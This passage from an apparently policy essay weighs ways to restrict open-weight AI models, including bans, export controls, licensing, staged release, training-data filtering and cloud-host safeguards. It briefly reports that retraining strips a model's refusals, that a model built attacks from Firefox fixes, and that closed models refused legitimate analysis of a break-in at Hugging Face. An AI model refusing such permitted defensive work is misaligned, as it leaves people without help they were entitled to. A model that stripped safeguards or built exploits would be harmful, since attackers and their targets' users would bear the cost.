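| Public disclosure of the use of Chinese models | Treasury and the White House science office | Under discussion |
| Promotion of American open models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | Sponsors of a bill in Congress | Advancing in September |

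The disclosure plan would require a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to disclose that use on its website. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a way to discourage Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers the bill in the last row.

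### Whether anyone could carry out a ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own digital systems). The first two questions are difficult because a ban has to define what it prohibits.

JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council gives some awkward cases: an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, an American start-up improving one, or someone hosting a derivative in Europe. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has already done the second by building its flagship model on one of Moonshot's.

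A ban on every model derived from a Chinese one would also cover allies' products. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, received government funding and that its configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Developers could hide a model's origin by altering those files. If the ban covered only the original Chinese models, developers could avoid it by retraining one for a few hours.

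The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president use emergency powers to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Someone challenging a ban on weights would make the same argument, but no court seems to have decided whether weights count as informational materials. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

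Even a lawful ban would have less effect than earlier bans on foreign software. The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus products also cut off their updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without them. A downloaded model, by contrast, keeps working just as well without updates.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued against a ban in July for a different reason. He worries that people will use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but the legitimate American businesses that would obey a ban are unlikely to be the ones doing so. I find this convincing. A ban would address dependence on China and possible hidden behaviour, but do little about deliberate misuse.

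### Why American export law leaves published weights alone

The US Export Administration Regulations control technology that leaves the country and technology that people in the United States share with foreigners. They generally do not apply to "published" technology, meaning technology that anyone can get without restrictions on passing it on. Most open weights easily fit this definition, but weights released under a licence that forbids redistribution might not.

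The Biden administration kept the exception for published models when it introduced the first American export control on model weights in January 2025. The control, number 4E091 on the Commerce Department's list, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, it "does not control the model weights of any AI model that has been 'published'".

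According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a company published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a rival's closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold. Someone retraining a published model would come under the control only after using more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the most advanced open model's total, whichever was higher. In this example the limit would be 5 × 10^25, more than twice the estimated training compute of Kimi K3.

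The Commerce Department does not currently enforce this control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A future administration could replace it and narrow the exception. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, which provides a precedent, but litigation over encryption also shows the constitutional risk. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could reply that nobody reads billions of weights to learn an idea, but researchers do study them, and whether the First Amendment protects weights is an open question.

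Controlling an open release would also end its openness, because the developer would have to check who each downloader was and refuse some of them. A separate Just Security article on software exports describes such screening as destroying the core of open access. The controls would do nothing about misuse inside the United States.

The government has acted quickly against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came in an unpublished letter, and access to Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to Lawfare.

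An American company about to publish weights could conceivably receive a similar letter, since unpublished weights are not yet exempt. The company would argue that putting them online for everybody is what makes a technology published. No case has settled this.

### Chokepoints before and after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is computing power, which developers need before they have any weights to publish.

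The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips in November, requiring American suppliers to get permission before selling them to overseas data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

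That limit is low compared with what a frontier model needs. If each chip could do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, 330 chips would take about two years to match the estimated training compute of Kimi K3. But a developer could spread its work over several data centres, each below the limit, which is one reason the identity checks matter.

Chip controls delay strong Chinese models, whether or not the models are dangerous. Developers can still use Chinese chips and the American ones they already have. Amodei supports the controls mainly because he fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI themselves. He adds that the controls indirectly slow the training of models that American law cannot reach. Distillation weakens the controls because it lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow.

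A second option is to act through the companies that host weights or rent out the hardware to run them. Their role begins after publication, when export law no longer has much effect.

### Licensing above a danger threshold

A licensing rule would still allow the release of most open models. Developers would submit models for testing before release and could publish the weights of those whose dangerous abilities stayed below a set level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if the tests held back open rivals, but its own models would have to pass them too.

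*Regulate, Don't Ban* makes a similar proposal for foreign models. The United States would allow any model on its market that passed tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. It would withdraw a model if later tests found a fault, though withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove the copies people already hold. The article defends the proposal by saying that China already screens all models before release. That overstates the Chinese rules, which require screening only for public services and mainly test their content.

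In Congress, the proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but relied on developers' own judgement.

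A licence for open weights would do little good without a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b, and testers would have to finish the test before the weights were released.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects both a ban on open models and an exemption for them. It proposes requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

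Foreign releases are the main difficulty. The United States could bar American sites and cloud companies from offering an unlicensed model, but Moonshot could still upload it from Beijing to a site outside the United States. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. The Just Security article goes further, suggesting a neutral international agency whose results all governments would accept.

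### Releasing in stages

*Beyond the Binary* proposes staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model as evidence about its safety builds up. The developer might start with outside testers, then sell access through an API, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and only then publish them. The steps before publication can be reversed, though a researcher could still leak the weights.

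Staged release also gives defenders time. Suppose closed models become able to exploit a common type of software flaw in January, and an open model can do the same in July. If the open model's developer offers it only through an API until October, software companies have three more months to find and fix such flaws with the closed models.

The extra months help much less against biological threats, because defences take years to build even in the best case. Amodei worries that AI could soon help people turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials.

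Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and Mistral sold access to Mistral Large 4 for about three weeks before doing the same, but both had already announced when they would publish. A staged release can protect people only if the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights.

### The argument over marginal risk

Opponents of restriction often argue that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it makes harm easier than it already was. If a model explains a laboratory procedure no better than a textbook, a search engine and last year's open models do together, withholding it protects nobody. The argument is strong for most releases, including Muse Glimmer, which came out when the stronger Kimi K3 was already public.

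The result depends on what the new model is compared with, and the fair comparison is with what attackers can actually use. Even if closed models can already do everything a new open model can, an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its refusals, its filters and the staff who ban accounts, so the closed model is not fully available to him.

If regulators compare each new open model only with earlier ones, small increases in ability can add up. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, eight points more than GLM-5.2. After four more steps of that size, open models would score 64%, yet no developer would have had to justify an increase of more than eight points. Regulators could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by setting a limit on ability that applies however small the increase over the previous model.

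Those who favour restriction start from the fact that nobody can undo a release. The industry letter against a ban, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Waiting for better evidence is more valuable when a mistake is permanent than when a product can be recalled.

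The short gap between closed and open models makes the question of restricting open weights more urgent. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model from about six months before. Even if the gap stays at six months, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available half a year later to anyone who can download a file, with no account that a company could close.

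Open models can also help defenders, which is an argument against restricting them, and the July break-in at Hugging Face supports it. The company wanted AI to analyse the attack, but the closed models it tried refused because the data contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days, according to Uren. This also kept the sensitive data inside the company. The case does not show that open models help defenders more overall, and a closed developer could offer verified security teams a version with fewer refusals. But few such programmes could take on a company in an emergency.

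### Competition and countries that depend on open models

Almost half of the founders who answered a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council article. Restricting these models would raise the founders' costs while foreign competitors kept access. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says restriction would entrench the leading laboratories, and one start-up founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back American open models the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI.

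Some of these witnesses have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Schnapper-Casteras is general counsel of a group with investments in AI. Their argument applies better to a general ban than to a licensing requirement that would affect a few models a year.

Restrictions on open weights could hurt other countries more than they hurt American start-ups. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are large language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Of those 40, 23 rely at least partly on somebody else's open weights, including four that combine them with training from scratch. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen, as does a model that the city of Rio de Janeiro published in June.

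Such countries have reason to prefer downloads to American services. At the G7 summit in June, after the order to Anthropic, President Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch". A country that has downloaded a model can keep it, but it depends on foreign developers for the next one. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), connects this dependence to Beijing's draft export controls. The options that China's commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

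### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Retraining can remove a model's refusals, so a developer that wants to publish weights can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker then has to train the model on that material.

In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the most thorough public test of filtering training data, using models with 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch. They used a list of terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then a classifier to decide which of these to remove. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and equally well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens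 of text about biological threats, the equivalent of about 2,000 books. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by methods applied after training.

Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect in the same year. They filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the model's accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by about a third. The two results are hard to compare because the teams used different models, filters and questions.

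The 6.9-billion-weight models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss-120b, but the model still did almost as well as a frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge. OpenAI did not publish an unfiltered version for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much the filtering achieved.

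A filter also has to catch nearly everything, and labelling trillions of tokens correctly is expensive. A newer method lets the model learn the dangerous subject but steers that knowledge into particular weights, which the developer deletes before release. In December 2025, Anthropic researchers used it to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker seven times as many retraining steps as it did after an ordinary method of making a model forget. In July Amodei called related research by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. The December experiment does not show whether the method works on a model with trillions of weights.

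Hacking skills are much harder to filter out of a model's training data than dangerous biology. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus appear in relatively few documents, and a coding assistant does not need them. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skills such as reading code, tracking how a program uses memory and fixing errors. A developer can remove collections of working attacks from the data, but removing the underlying skills would ruin the coding assistant.

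The model may also get the information it needs for an attack from the task itself. When GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox security fixes, the published fixes showed where the flaws were, so filtering old attack code out of its training data would not have hidden that information. Because developers train models by rewarding them for solving programming problems, a model can also work out methods that appeared in none of its training text. Filtering may therefore make an open release safer in biology while leaving most of the model's hacking ability in place.

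### What hosts and cloud companies can do

A site that hosts weights can delete a model, block downloads, or make users identify themselves before downloading. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to share their contact details first. Hosts can also recognise exact copies of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but compressing or retraining a model changes the fingerprint.

Model hosts have blocked or banned some models, mostly over offensive content. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a researcher had trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. In 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to depict real people, partly under pressure from payment companies. No major host appears to have removed a frontier model because of what it could do in hacking or biology.

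Deleting a model's weights after release can achieve little. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other users had already copied the weights and soon reposted them.

Cloud companies have more control over large models. Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so most users will rent hardware or pay someone to run it for them. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Amazon's cloud offers some from Z.ai, according to The Straits Times. A company that runs a model for its customers can filter its inputs and outputs, keep records and close accounts. These measures restore many of the safeguards that are lost when people download a model.

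Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that the firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. How much these firms can see depends on what they sell. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may know who the customer is and how many chips they use, but not which model they are running. To find out, it would have to inspect its customers' work, and many customers pay for a service that does not do this.

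The law could require cloud companies to check the identity of customers making large rentals and to put filters on any capable model they host. This would affect attackers who need K3, but not those who can manage with Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single consumer graphics card.
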